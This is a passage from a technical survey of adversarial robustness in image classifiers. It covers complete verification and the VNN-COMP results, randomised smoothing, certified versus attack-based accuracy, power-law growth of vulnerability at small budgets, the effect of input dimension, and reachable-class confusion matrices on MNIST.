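| Pixels changed | Possible pixel sets | Images no known attack fools | Images proved robust | Mean time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0 × 10^7 | 89 | 89 | 0.9 s |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^10 | 80 | 80 | 30 s |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^12 | 70 | 61 | 188 s |
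| 6 | 3.2 × 10^14 | 60 | 29 | 375 s |

At budgets of three and four pixels, the upper bound from the attack equals the lower bound from the proof, so robust accuracy on these images is exactly 89% and 80%, respectively. At six pixels it could be anywhere from 29% to 60%. The times leave out failed attempts, so the total time rises even faster than the last column shows.

At a budget of three pixels, FocusBranch proved robustness for 99.8% of the images that no known attack could fool, across all 13 networks tested. Deng and colleagues left out the two hardest networks at larger budgets. On the other 11, FocusBranch proved robustness for 98.8% of such images at four pixels, 86.6% (641 of 740) at five, and 56.8% (367 of 646) at six. The best earlier verifier managed 375 of the 740 at five pixels. Almost all these networks were small MNIST or Fashion-MNIST classifiers. On the single CIFAR-10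 network, the comparison covered only ten images and a budget of three pixels.

### The verification competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on common problems and equally priced hardware since 2020. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams entered and one withdrew. The competition had 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted to include, and nine extended ones. α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points, and NeuralSAT came second with 1,430.2. α,β-CROWN proved 1,493 properties and refuted 1,082.

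The image benchmarks included residual networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet), small vision transformers for CIFAR-10, and VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. In some of the VGG-16 problems, the adversary could change only one pixel.

High scores on such problems don't imply high certified accuracy, because benchmark designers remove easy cases. For the vision transformers, they discarded images on which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts succeeded and images that simple linear bounds could verify. The budget was only 1/255, and the transformers had two or three layers and about 60% clean accuracy.

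*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the July 2026 competition had 24 regular and six extended benchmarks and ranked 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems. Vibecheck came a close second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

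One entrant, SuperSimple, runs PGD, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without trying branch-and-bound if neither proves the property. It found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, compared with 1,182 and 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Part of the difference arises because SuperSimple took part in only 17 benchmarks, but the results still suggest that attacks find most counterexamples and that branch-and-bound mainly adds proofs.

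*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that leading verifiers often solve different problems, which an overall ranking does not show. Running several can therefore settle more cases than running the best one alone.

Verifiers are software and can be wrong. In 2026 the organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN. In 2025 they found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. Rounding can also invalidate proofs, because most verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the deployed network rounds at every step. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) accounts for rounding errors in the certificate, but as a result it certifies fewer images, and it could certify none for networks running in 16-bit arithmetic.

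### Critical budgets, image by image

A complete verifier can also measure how large a perturbation an adversary needs for each image. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues define an image's *critical ε* as the largest budget at which the label provably stays correct. In theory, this equals the smallest adversarial distance, which proofs approach from below.

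The program uses a form of binary search to find the critical budget, at which a wrong class first becomes reachable. A proof that no wrong class is reachable at one budget also holds for every smaller budget, and a counterexample remains valid at every larger one. Queries near the critical budget tend to take longest, so the program tests several budgets in parallel and cancels any query that another result has made unnecessary.

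For 11 of 12 MNIST networks that verification researchers often use, a statistical test supported a log-normal distribution of critical budgets, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The median budget and the standard deviation of the logarithms then determine the whole robustness curve. If the median is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.5, about 92% of correctly classified images withstand a budget of 0.01, half withstand 0.02 and 8% withstand 0.04.

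The distributions for training and test images did not differ significantly, so these networks were about as robust on new images as on those they were trained on. An image that was robust for one network also tended to be robust for others, though there were clear exceptions.

The log-normal pattern may not extend much further, since most adversarially trained networks in the study didn't follow it. For some networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, complete verification took so much computation that Bosman and colleagues could only place the critical budgets within wide ranges.

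### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* gives a guarantee without analysing the network's layers at all. Instead of certifying a network f, it certifies a new classifier built from f. To label an image x, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on many noisy copies, and returns the most common label. Suppose f gives the correct label with probability p > ½ under this noise. Then no change with ℓ2 length below

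R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

The formula comes from the most fragile network among all those that are right with probability p. This network has a flat decision boundary, which must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x for the noisy image to stay on the correct side with probability p. An adversary who moves the image straight to the boundary lowers that probability to exactly ½. For any other network with the same p, a move of the same length leaves the probability at ½ or higher.

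With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the radius is 0.58. For the radius to reach the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, p must be at least 0.977 at this noise level, but only 0.841 if σ is 0.5. More noise extends the radius for a given p, but it also makes images harder to recognise, which lowers p.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so the program estimates it by sampling and uses a lower confidence limit. Sampling can miss rare wrong labels, but these don't change the smoothed label, which depends only on the majority. The number of samples does limit the radius. If all 100,000 noisy copies get the correct label, the 99.9% lower confidence limit on p is 0.99993, and the radius is 3.8σ. Even a million correct copies would raise it only to about 4.3σ.

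Randomized smoothing works for networks of any size, which is why most certification on ImageNet uses it. It requires many runs of the network per image, and its guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier and has a small chance of being wrong. Gaussian noise suits ℓ2 budgets, while *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses uniform noise for ℓ1 and reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 83.8% at a budget of 0.5 and 75.7% at 3.0. Both budgets are far below the usual ℓ1 budget of 12.

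### Certified accuracy and the gap to attack scores

For ℓ∞ budgets, most work on certified training uses a plain seven-layer convolutional network and the budgets in the table below, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) does. The figures are from Ladner and colleagues and cover 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image for the verifier, α,β-CROWN. The last column shows what certified accuracy would be if every image on which the verifier ran out of time were robust.

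| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | With all timeouts robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | seven-layer | 83.54% | 66.04% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wider version | 85.37% | 60.28% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | seven-layer | 57.19% | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wider version | 57.74% | 34.60% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | seven-layer | 41.21% | 27.81% | 30.17% |
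| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wider version | 41.89% | 28.35% | 32.36% |

At 2/255, the wider CIFAR-10 network has lower certified accuracy than the other network but may be more robust, since the verifier timed out on 14.33% of images. Timeouts were rarer at 8/255, although a larger budget makes any given network harder to verify. This is probably because each network was trained for its own budget, and training for a larger budget puts more emphasis on tight bounds and greatly reduces clean accuracy.

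These results are strong for ReLU networks, but they are not the highest at every budget. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that networks designed to have small Lipschitz constants have the best results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

The best attack-based score at that budget is 73.71%, about 38 points above the 35.49% in the table, but the two scores come from different networks. Proof and attack give nearly the same result for the certified network, whose robust accuracy lies between 35.49% and 36.83%. The 73.71% belongs to a far larger WideResNet with much better clean accuracy. No verifier can produce useful bounds for that network, so its true robust accuracy could be lower. So far, researchers must choose between a network whose robustness they can prove and one that seems more robust but has no proof.

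On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise before classification. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that its method outperforms all the leading methods it was compared with on ImageNet except those that use diffusion models, and runs 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion-based methods.

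The 71% is not directly comparable to the 62.12% that the best ImageNet model scores under ℓ∞ attack at 4/255, because the budgets are very different. If every value in an ImageNet picture moves by the same amount, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows each to move by at most 0.5/√150,528, or about a third of one brightness step. The ℓ∞ benchmark allows every value to move by up to four steps.

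## Why vulnerability grows steadily at small budgets

As the budget rises from zero, an attack first changes the predicted labels of the images closest to a decision boundary. Each label changes all at once, but the share of images with changed labels tends to grow smoothly, and roughly in proportion to the budget when the budget is very small. Treating the network as linear near each image explains most of this pattern.

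### From small margins to a straight line

Let m be the margin of a correctly classified image, and let v be the amount by which an attack lowers that margin per unit of budget. While the budget is small, the margin under attack is about m − vε. It reaches zero, and the label changes, at a distance of about

d ≈ m / v

For a linear classifier, the best attack makes v equal to the dual norm of the weight differences, which gives the exact formula again. For a deep network, v depends on the gradient at the image and on how well the attack uses that gradient.

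The attack fools the images whose margins are smaller than vε. If margins near zero have a density p(0), meaning the share of images per unit of margin, the fooled share is

E(ε) ≈ p(0) · v̄ · ε

where v̄ is the average of v over images with small margins. Suppose 2% of images have margins between 0 and 0.5, spread evenly, so that p(0) is 0.04. If the attack lowers each margin by 2 per brightness step of 1/255, a budget of a tenth of a step fools 0.8% of images and a fifth of a step fools 1.6%.

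The straight line depends on p(0) being finite and above zero. If no image had a margin below 0.5, the attack in this example would not succeed on any image until the budget reached a quarter of a step. If the density near zero were proportional to m instead of constant, doubling the budget would quadruple the fooled share. In general, a density proportional to m^k gives a share proportional to ε^(k+1).

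*Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) proves a version of this argument for ℓ2 attacks on two-class networks. Suppose the margin's gradient has length g at the image and changes by at most L per unit of distance. A step of length ε against the gradient then lowers the margin by at least gε − Lε²/2. If ε is at most g/L, the drop is at least gε/2, so the step fools the network on every image with m/g below ε/2. Within this range, curvature therefore reduces the first-order effect by at most half. For larger ε the guarantee no longer holds, because the gradient may vanish before the step reaches the boundary. ReLU networks don't meet the smoothness condition, because their gradients jump wherever a ReLU switches on or off.

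### The exponents of 2017

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) report the main measurements in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*. They subtracted accuracy under attack from clean accuracy to get the added error, and fitted it at small budgets with a power law, A·ε^B, where ε is the budget. If B is 1, the added error is proportional to the budget. Doubling the budget multiplies the added error by 1.9 if B is 0.9, by 2.5 if B is 1.3 and by 5.7 if B is 2.5.

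| Data and networks | Attack | Exponent B |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, several large networks | fast gradient sign | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 32-layer ResNet | fast gradient sign | 0.99 |
| MNIST, many randomly chosen designs | fast gradient sign | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| MNIST with shuffled labels | fast gradient sign | 1.2 |
| MNIST, one fully connected network | single ℓ2 step | 1.1 |
| MNIST, same network | PGD, 20 steps | 1.3 |
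| ImageNet, several large networks | one step towards the least likely class | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | one step towards the least likely class | 1.8 to 2.5 |

The MNIST architectures ranged from a linear model to fully connected networks with four hidden layers and small convolutional networks. In the shuffled-label experiment, the network memorised random labels for all the digits, so it learned nothing that could carry over to new images. Its added error on the training set still followed nearly the same law.

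The power law held for the ImageNet networks below ε = 0.2 on the 0–255 scale, a fifth of one brightness step, and for the CIFAR-10 network up to a full step. At ε = 0.2, every ImageNet network already had 10 to 25% added error. Saving an image altered this little as an ordinary image file would round every value back to the original, so budgets this small matter only for an adversary who can feed unrounded numbers to the network.

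Adversarial training with single-step attacks helped at budgets from 0.2 to 32 but made little difference below 0.2. At 0.2, NASNet-A, an ordinarily trained network with the best clean accuracy in the study, had less added error than two adversarially trained networks.

Cubuk and colleagues tested the linear approximation by comparing, for every MNIST test image, the budget that changed the label with the budget predicted from the logits and gradients. The two agreed closely when the budget was small. In more than 95% of successful fast-gradient attacks at budgets below 50 (on the 0–255 scale), the new label was the class originally ranked second, which is why the gap between the top two logits is the one that matters.

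The agreement between such different networks is weak evidence of a deeper similarity, because an exponent of 1 requires only a finite, non-zero density of small margins, which almost any smooth spread of margins would have. Two networks with the same exponent can still differ greatly in how vulnerable they are, because vulnerability depends on the multiplier, p(0)·v̄.

Neither factor in the multiplier is meaningful on its own. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten makes small margins ten times rarer and the attack ten times faster, but doesn't change any predicted label at any budget. This makes one of the paper's experiments harder to interpret. A training penalty on uncertain predictions made small margins rarer, and the MNIST networks did better against white-box attacks but not significantly better against black-box ones. Some of the white-box gain may therefore have come from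 the attacks working less well.

### When the attack sets the exponent

Steps towards the least likely class don't fit the simple account. A step succeeds if it causes any misclassification, not only one into the least likely class. But a step chosen to raise the lowest logit may do little to close the gap between the two highest. Cubuk and colleagues call the resulting exponent anomalous and do not derive it.

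An exponent near 2 is a property of this attack, not of the network. Suppose this attack has an exponent of 2, an ordinary attack has an exponent of 1, and both fool the same number of images at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.02, this attack would fool only a tenth as many images as the ordinary one. The other images that the ordinary attack fools are vulnerable too, so a curve measured with the weaker attack would be far too flat near zero.

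A fitted exponent can be slightly above 1 even when the exponent in the limit of small budgets is exactly 1, because the fit measures the average steepness over a range of budgets. If the added error were ε + ε² in some unit, the limiting exponent would be 1, but the local exponent at ε = 0.25 would be 1.2. A density of margins that rises gently away from zero would have this effect, and might account for the MNIST values of 1.2 and 1.3.

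### Closeness to lower-ranked classes

The same paper predicts how often Δⱼ, the gap between the highest logit and the j-th highest, is small. Δⱼ is smaller than some small t only if all j − 1 classes ranked from second to j-th have logits within t of the highest. If the logits are independent draws from one smooth distribution, each of these classes does so with a probability roughly proportional to t. The probability that all of them do is then proportional to t^(j−1), and the density of Δⱼ at t is proportional to t^(j−2).

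For an attack that closes these gaps at a steady rate, the share of images on which the j-th class draws level with the original top class should therefore grow as ε^(j−1). Ten independent logits, each uniform between 0 and 1, show the pattern:

| Class rank | Within 0.01 of the top | Within 0.02 of the top | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 9.6% | 18.3% | 1.9 |
| Third | 0.43% | 1.6% | 3.8 |
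| Fourth | 0.011% | 0.086% | 7.6 |

The ratios approach 2, 4 and 8 as the distances shrink.

In trained networks, the density of the gap to the second class did level off near zero, as predicted, and the exponents for lower ranks rose with j. For large j, though, they were usually not whole numbers. Cubuk and colleagues suspect correlations between logits, which is plausible because a picture that looks a little like a beagle also looks a little like a basset hound. In the extreme case where two classes' logits always move together, the third-ranked class is close whenever the second is, and its exponent drops from 2 to 1. The prediction for the second-ranked class hardly depends on independence, because it requires only a finite density of small gaps.

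### Why larger images can make the line steeper

Cubuk and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are caused by the large number of images with small margins, not by the high dimension of images. We can't tell from the exponents whether this is right, because dimension could act through v̄ and make the line steeper without bending it. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) argue in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that dimension does act this way.

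A small attack raises the loss by about ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. Under an ℓ∞ budget, this norm is the sum of the absolute gradients over all d pixel values. Before training, programmers usually draw the weights of a neuron connected to every pixel at random with variance 1/d, so that its output has a sensible size whatever the number of inputs. A typical weight is then about 1/√d. If an adversary moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the neuron's output, each pixel contributes about ε/√d, and the output rises by about ε√d in total.

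With normally distributed weights, an adversary who changes every pixel value by one brightness step can move this neuron's output by about 0.17 for a CIFAR-10 image and 1.2 for an ImageNet image. Random changes of one step up or down mostly cancel and move the output by about 0.004 in both cases. Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that the adversary's effect would grow in proportion to d, the number of pixel values, because they held the typical weight fixed as images grew.

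Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the √d growth for fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks at the start of training. The number of paths from a pixel to an output multiplies from layer to layer, but the standard starting weights shrink by exactly enough to compensate, so the result doesn't depend on the network's design. The proof assumes that the weights are random and independent, and that ReLUs switch off half their inputs regardless of those weights. It doesn't cover residual networks, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the same principles to apply there.

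At the start of training, the first-order effect grows as √d only if the ℓ2 budget also grows as √d, which keeps the typical change per pixel constant. For a fixed ℓ2 budget, the effect does not grow with d.

Training changes the weights, so whether the result still holds afterward has to be tested. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained similar convolutional networks at each size. After ordinary training, the sum of absolute gradients still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it. Stronger adversarial training weakened this dependence and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall. They found much the same dependence when they shrank real 256-pixel photographs instead of enlarging small images.

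During training, gradients shrank on the training images and grew on the test images, and the gap between them widened as √d. This suggests why training alone doesn't remove the problem, since a network may behave more like an untrained one away from the images it has learned.

In later experiments, vulnerability also grew with image size, but more slowly than the theory predicts. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained separate networks on the same photographs at 64 to 400 pixels a side. Over that range √d grows 6.25-fold, so the change per pixel needed to fool the network should shrink by the same factor. On photographs of vegetable seeds, the root-mean-square change sufficient to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 90% of images fell from about 4.0 brightness steps to 1.7, a factor of 2.4. For an adversarially trained EfficientNet, the factor was 5.5. These figures cover nearly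 all the images, not just those near a boundary, so they test a first-order theory only loosely.

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) found the same trend in ResNet-18 networks that told dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. Vulnerability increased with resolution, while the number of directions in which the photographs really vary stayed almost constant. The added pixels seem to have helped the adversary more than the classifier.

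### Tests on later networks

No later study seems to have refitted the 2017 exponents on current networks. The closest test, in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023), concerns v instead of the density of margins. It lets PGD change only k of an image's d pixel values, chosen at random. For a linear classifier, this multiplies the effect of an attack by about (k/d)^(1/q), where ℓq is the dual of the norm that limits the attack. An adversary limited to a tenth of the values should therefore need ten times the ℓ∞ budget, or about 3.2 times the ℓ2 budget, for the same success rate.

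Godfrey and colleagues found that the prediction held well for a small MNIST network, a CIFAR-10 ResNet-9 and an ImageNet ResNet-50. After they rescaled the budgets in this way, the success curves for different k nearly coincided. The prediction did not hold cleanly for ℓ1, where the best linear attack concentrates on the pixels with the steepest gradients and a random selection may leave those out. The researchers did not try to identify the shape of the common curve, so the experiment doesn't show whether it starts as a straight line.

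Defences also provide evidence for the first-order account. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), networks trained on clean images with a penalty on the size of the input gradient came close to the best robustness then known on ImageNet. The method worked only in networks with smooth activation functions, including modern vision transformers. This limitation fits the first-order account, because a gradient measured at the image is a better guide to nearby points when it changes slowly. The results would be hard to explain if first-order effects no longer mattered in modern designs.

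Bosman and colleagues found log-normal critical budgets for most of the MNIST networks they verified. A log-normal distribution has a density of zero at zero, so it can't agree with a straight line all the way down to zero. If the median were 0.02 and the logarithms had a standard deviation of 0.5, halving the budget from 0.01 to 0.005 would cut the share of images fooled from 8% to 0.3%, whereas a straight line would give 4%. Both descriptions may still be adequate over the range where there are data, since a statistical test of the whole distribution has little power in a tail that contains only a few images.

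Small samples would also limit a new fit. The minimum-norm attacks of Scionis and colleagues suit this task well because they trace the whole curve. But with 1,000 images per model, a 2% attack success rate represents only 20 images. If doubling the budget raises that count to 40, the estimated exponent is 1 with a standard error of about 0.23, too large to distinguish 0.9 from 1.3. Using 10,000 images would reduce the standard error to about 0.07.

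### Where the curve bends

Added error can grow linearly with ε only at small budgets. If an ImageNet network with 25% added error at ε = 0.2 continued on the same line, it would reach 100% at ε = 0.8, well short of the standard budget of 4. Once the attack has fooled the images with small margins, the remaining images need larger changes, over which the gradient no longer stays constant.

Cubuk and colleagues found that the added error levels off at large budgets, and suggest that a different mechanism operates there. The attacks probably cause part of this plateau, because a single long step can overshoot a region of misclassified images and end at an image the classifier labels correctly. Under the strongest possible attack, the added error never falls as the budget grows, and it must be high once the adversary can turn every image the same grey.

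How soon the flat-boundary approximation fails depends on how the network was trained. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the curvature of CIFAR-10 boundaries at points close to test images. At every point, the boundary curved inward in some directions and outward in others, and it curved much more in the directions that attacks use than in random ones. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter and more distant. Changing the network's design or accuracy had much less effect. The approximation may therefore be most accurate, relative to the distance involved, for the networks that are hardest to fool.

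### How a rough boundary changes the rate

The straight line also has a geometric explanation. An adversary with ℓ2 budget r can change the labels of all inputs within r of a decision boundary. If the boundary is a smooth surface of finite area and the inputs are spread evenly enough around it, the share of inputs within r of it is proportional to r. If the boundary winds around ever smaller pockets, it has more area at finer scales, and the share can grow faster when r is near zero.

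Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, work out the possible rates for two-class problems. In their setting, each input x has a probability η(x) of belonging to class 1, and the ideal classifier without an adversary picks the likelier class. Two numbers describe the problem. The smoothness β says how gradually η varies in its roughest direction. The margin exponent α limits how many inputs are nearly a coin toss: the share with η within t of ½ is at most proportional to t^α. In the worst case over all such problems, the unavoidable extra error from an attack of size r scales as follows:

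| Condition | Growth of the extra error |
|---|---|
| αβ < 1 | r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) |
| αβ = 1 and β > 1 | r · log(e/r) |
| αβ > 1, or αβ = 1 and β ≤ 1 | r |

The exponent in the first row is below 1. It is 0.75 when β = 1 and α = ½, so an adversary with a tenth of the budget still causes more than a sixth of the damage.

The fractional power comes from small pockets of width h in which the likelier class switches. A classifier that follows the switch leaves a strip of width about r exposed to attack along the pocket's edge. One that ignores the pocket mislabels it even without an attack, which adds about h^(β+1) to the error, the pocket's width times the amount by which η differs from ½ there. The strip width r and the added error h^(β+1) are equal when h is r^(1/(β+1)). The condition on α allows about h^(αβ−1) such pockets, and multiplying this number by r gives the first row of the table.

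Most of the exponents for ordinary attacks in 2017 were close to 1, as a boundary without such fine pockets would produce. Values above 1 don't conflict with the theory, because it describes the worst case and a particular problem can be easier. The comparison is only suggestive, because the theory assumes that inputs fill the whole cube of possible values with a density never close to zero, whereas photographs occupy a tiny part of it. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on data with one to three input features, and leave open whether the same geometry explains the behaviour of neural networks.

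## How many classes come within reach as the budget grows

An image counts as lost on a robustness curve as soon as one wrong class comes within reach. At larger budgets the adversary may be able to choose among several wrong labels, which can matter. For example, a stop sign is less dangerous if the adversary can only make the classifier mistake it for a yield sign than if the adversary can make the classifier mistake it for any sign.

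### A confusion matrix for reachable classes

A confusion matrix shows how often a classifier gives each label to unaltered images of each class. Kuriabov and colleagues extend it to altered images with a *tolerance-region confusion matrix*, in which the entry in row i and column j is the share of class-i images from which class j is reachable within a tolerance τ. Several classes can be reachable from the same image, so a row can add up to more than 1. As τ grows, each entry rises or stays the same.

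The illustration uses points in a plane from four classes. The classifier labels every unaltered point correctly, so its ordinary confusion matrix has only zeros off the diagonal. Within an ℓ2 tolerance of 0.30, an adversary can get about 74% of the class-0 points classified as class 1, about 14% as class 2, and none as class 3. Robust accuracy on class 0 is therefore at most about 26%, but that figure does not show that class 3 is out of reach.

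Each entry off the diagonal amounts to a targeted attack, which on photographs needs only modestly larger changes than an untargeted one.

### What the tolerance measures

For MNIST, τ limits the sum of two terms: the squared ℓ2 length of the change, and a penalty for every pair of changed pixels. The penalty is small if the pixels are neighbours and close to 1 if they are far apart. It also depends on how much each pixel changed, but it levels off quickly, so a change of 0.3 counts for about 90% of the maximum. The penalty is meant to favour compact edits that a person could describe, such as an extra stroke, over scattered specks.

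If each pair counts once, turning 25 widely separated pixels from black to white gives a perturbation size of about 325, while turning a solid 5 × 5 block white gives about 188. Shifting all 784 pixels by 8/255 gives about 7,200, ten times the largest tolerance in the experiment, even though the shift is very small by the ℓ∞ standards of MNIST. A tolerance τ therefore has no equivalent ℓ∞ budget ε.

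The search minimises two terms together: the gap between the target class's probability and the highest probability among the other classes, and the tolerance cost multiplied by a weight λ. The program repeats the search for a range of values of λ and, among the changes that produced the target label, keeps the one with the lowest tolerance cost. Class j counts as reachable if that cost is at most τ.

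### Results on MNIST

A single number, the vulnerability index, summarises the entries off the diagonal:

γv = (1 / KN) · Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} C_ij

Here K is the number of classes, N is the number of images, and C_ij is the number of class-i images from which class j is reachable. The double sum counts every pair of an image and a wrong class reachable from it, so dividing it by N gives the mean number of reachable wrong classes per image. Since MNIST has ten classes, that mean equals 10·γv. Each image has only nine wrong classes, so γv can't exceed 0.9.

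Kuriabov and colleagues tested four classifiers on 100 MNIST images, ten of each digit. The classifiers were logistic regression, which is linear; a decision tree, which applies a sequence of yes-or-no tests; a random forest, which combines many such trees; and a small convolutional network. The table gives γv, with the mean number of wrong classes in brackets.

| Classifier | τ = 120 | τ = 350 | τ = 700 |
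|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.280 (2.80) | 0.737 (7.37) | 0.900 (9.00) |
| Logistic regression | 0.106 (1.06) | 0.206 (2.06) | 0.278 (2.78) |
| Decision tree | 0.045 (0.45) | 0.073 (0.73) | 0.098 (0.98) |
| Random forest | 0.006 (0.06) | 0.016 (0.16) | 0.027 (0.27) |

The paper describes the network's matrix at the largest tolerance as nearly saturated, but 0.900 is the maximum. The search counted all nine wrong classes as reachable from every one of the 100 images. (The paper gives the lowest tolerance as 120 where it describes the experiment and as 110 where it discusses the results.)

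### Is the network the least robust of the four?

Kuriabov and colleagues conclude that the convolutional network is clearly less robust than the other models, despite having the highest accuracy on unaltered images. The difference in robustness is too large to be due to chance. The number of wrong classes per image lies between 0 and 9, so its mean over 100 images has a standard error of at most about 0.45, and at τ = 350 the network's mean is 5.3 higher than logistic regression's. The small sample is a bigger problem for individual entries of the matrix, each of which is based on ten images.

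A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the search did not treat the four classifiers alike. The search needs gradients, and a tree has no usable ones because its output stays constant and then jumps. Kuriabov and colleagues therefore trained smooth neural networks to imitate the tree, the forest and the logistic regression, searched for changes on these substitutes, and checked every result on the original classifier. The check ensures that the label changes, but a failed search is only weak evidence that the original is robust, because the original may have weak points that its substitute lacks. The search on the convolutional network used that network's own gradients, whereas an attack that relies on a substitute's gradients can be much weaker, as the CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues showed.

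The comparison would have been fairer if the search on the convolutional network had also used a substitute. A direct search was also possible on logistic regression, which has usable gradients. The results show that the network is very vulnerable at these tolerances, but without either test they don't show how much safer the other three classifiers are.

One of the search's conventions could also inflate the counts. If the search reaches a class at every value of λ, the class counts as reachable at all three tolerances, however large the smallest change found. This is harmless when the classifier already assigns that label to the unchanged image. In other cases, the convention can count a class for which no change within τ is known. It probably affects the convolutional network most, because searches on that network succeeded most often.

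A low γv isn't always a good sign either. A classifier that labels every image "3" has one wrong class in reach for 90 of the 100 images and none for the other ten, so its γv is 0.09 at every tolerance, which is always lower than logistic regression's.

Kuriabov and colleagues average the diagonal of the matrix into a second index, γa. An image counts towards γa if its true class is reachable. Correctly classified images meet this condition without any change, and misclassified images also meet it once the tolerance allows a change that corrects them. The index therefore starts at clean accuracy and rises towards 1 as the tolerance grows. Kuriabov and colleagues describe it as capturing robust accuracy, but robust accuracy starts at the same point and falls.

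### When the new label is correct

Some of those nine "wrong" classes may have been correct, because a large enough budget lets the adversary redraw one digit as another. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how small a change can do this on MNIST. For each digit, their program searched the dataset for the closest image of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to resemble it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original.

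| Change allowed | Made by | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels (ℓ0), typically 25 | program | 55% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3 | program | 21% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4 | program | 37% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4 | hand | 88% |

Any change to 25 pixels measures at most 325 on the scale used by Kuriabov and colleagues, or 625 if their formula counts each pair twice. Half of the successful ℓ0 changes therefore fit within the largest tolerance, and probably within the middle one. Even a perfect classifier would have some off-diagonal entries at those tolerances.

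In the earlier experiment in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 349 people classified MNIST digits that an attack had altered to fool a network. They still got about 90% right as long as the attack changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, or 112 of them. Tramèr and colleagues found that a quarter as many pixels were enough to change people's answers, but the two results are compatible because Tramèr and colleagues chose pixels that matter to people. An attack on a network changes pixels that matter to the network, most of which turn out not to matter much to people.

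Jacobsen and colleagues use the term *invariance-based* adversarial examples for images, such as digits redrawn to look like other digits, on which a network keeps its old answer. One MNIST network was proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test images under every ℓ∞ change up to 0.4. The proof is valid, but it treats the original label as correct even when the change has turned the image into a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues used a program to alter 100 digits within that budget. The network gave the original label for 96% of them but agreed with the human labels for only 63%. On digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

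Training for larger budgets makes this failure more common. When digits were altered within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 so that people gave them a new label, an undefended network agreed with the new label in 33% of cases, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that such training succeeds because MNIST is unusually tidy. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 even after large ℓ∞ changes, although brightness has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Shifting and rotating the training images brought the robust networks closer to human judgement, but the undefended network still agreed with people more often. As of 2023, according to *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, no known method improved resistance to these altered images while keeping ordinary robustness.

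### Distances between real images of different classes

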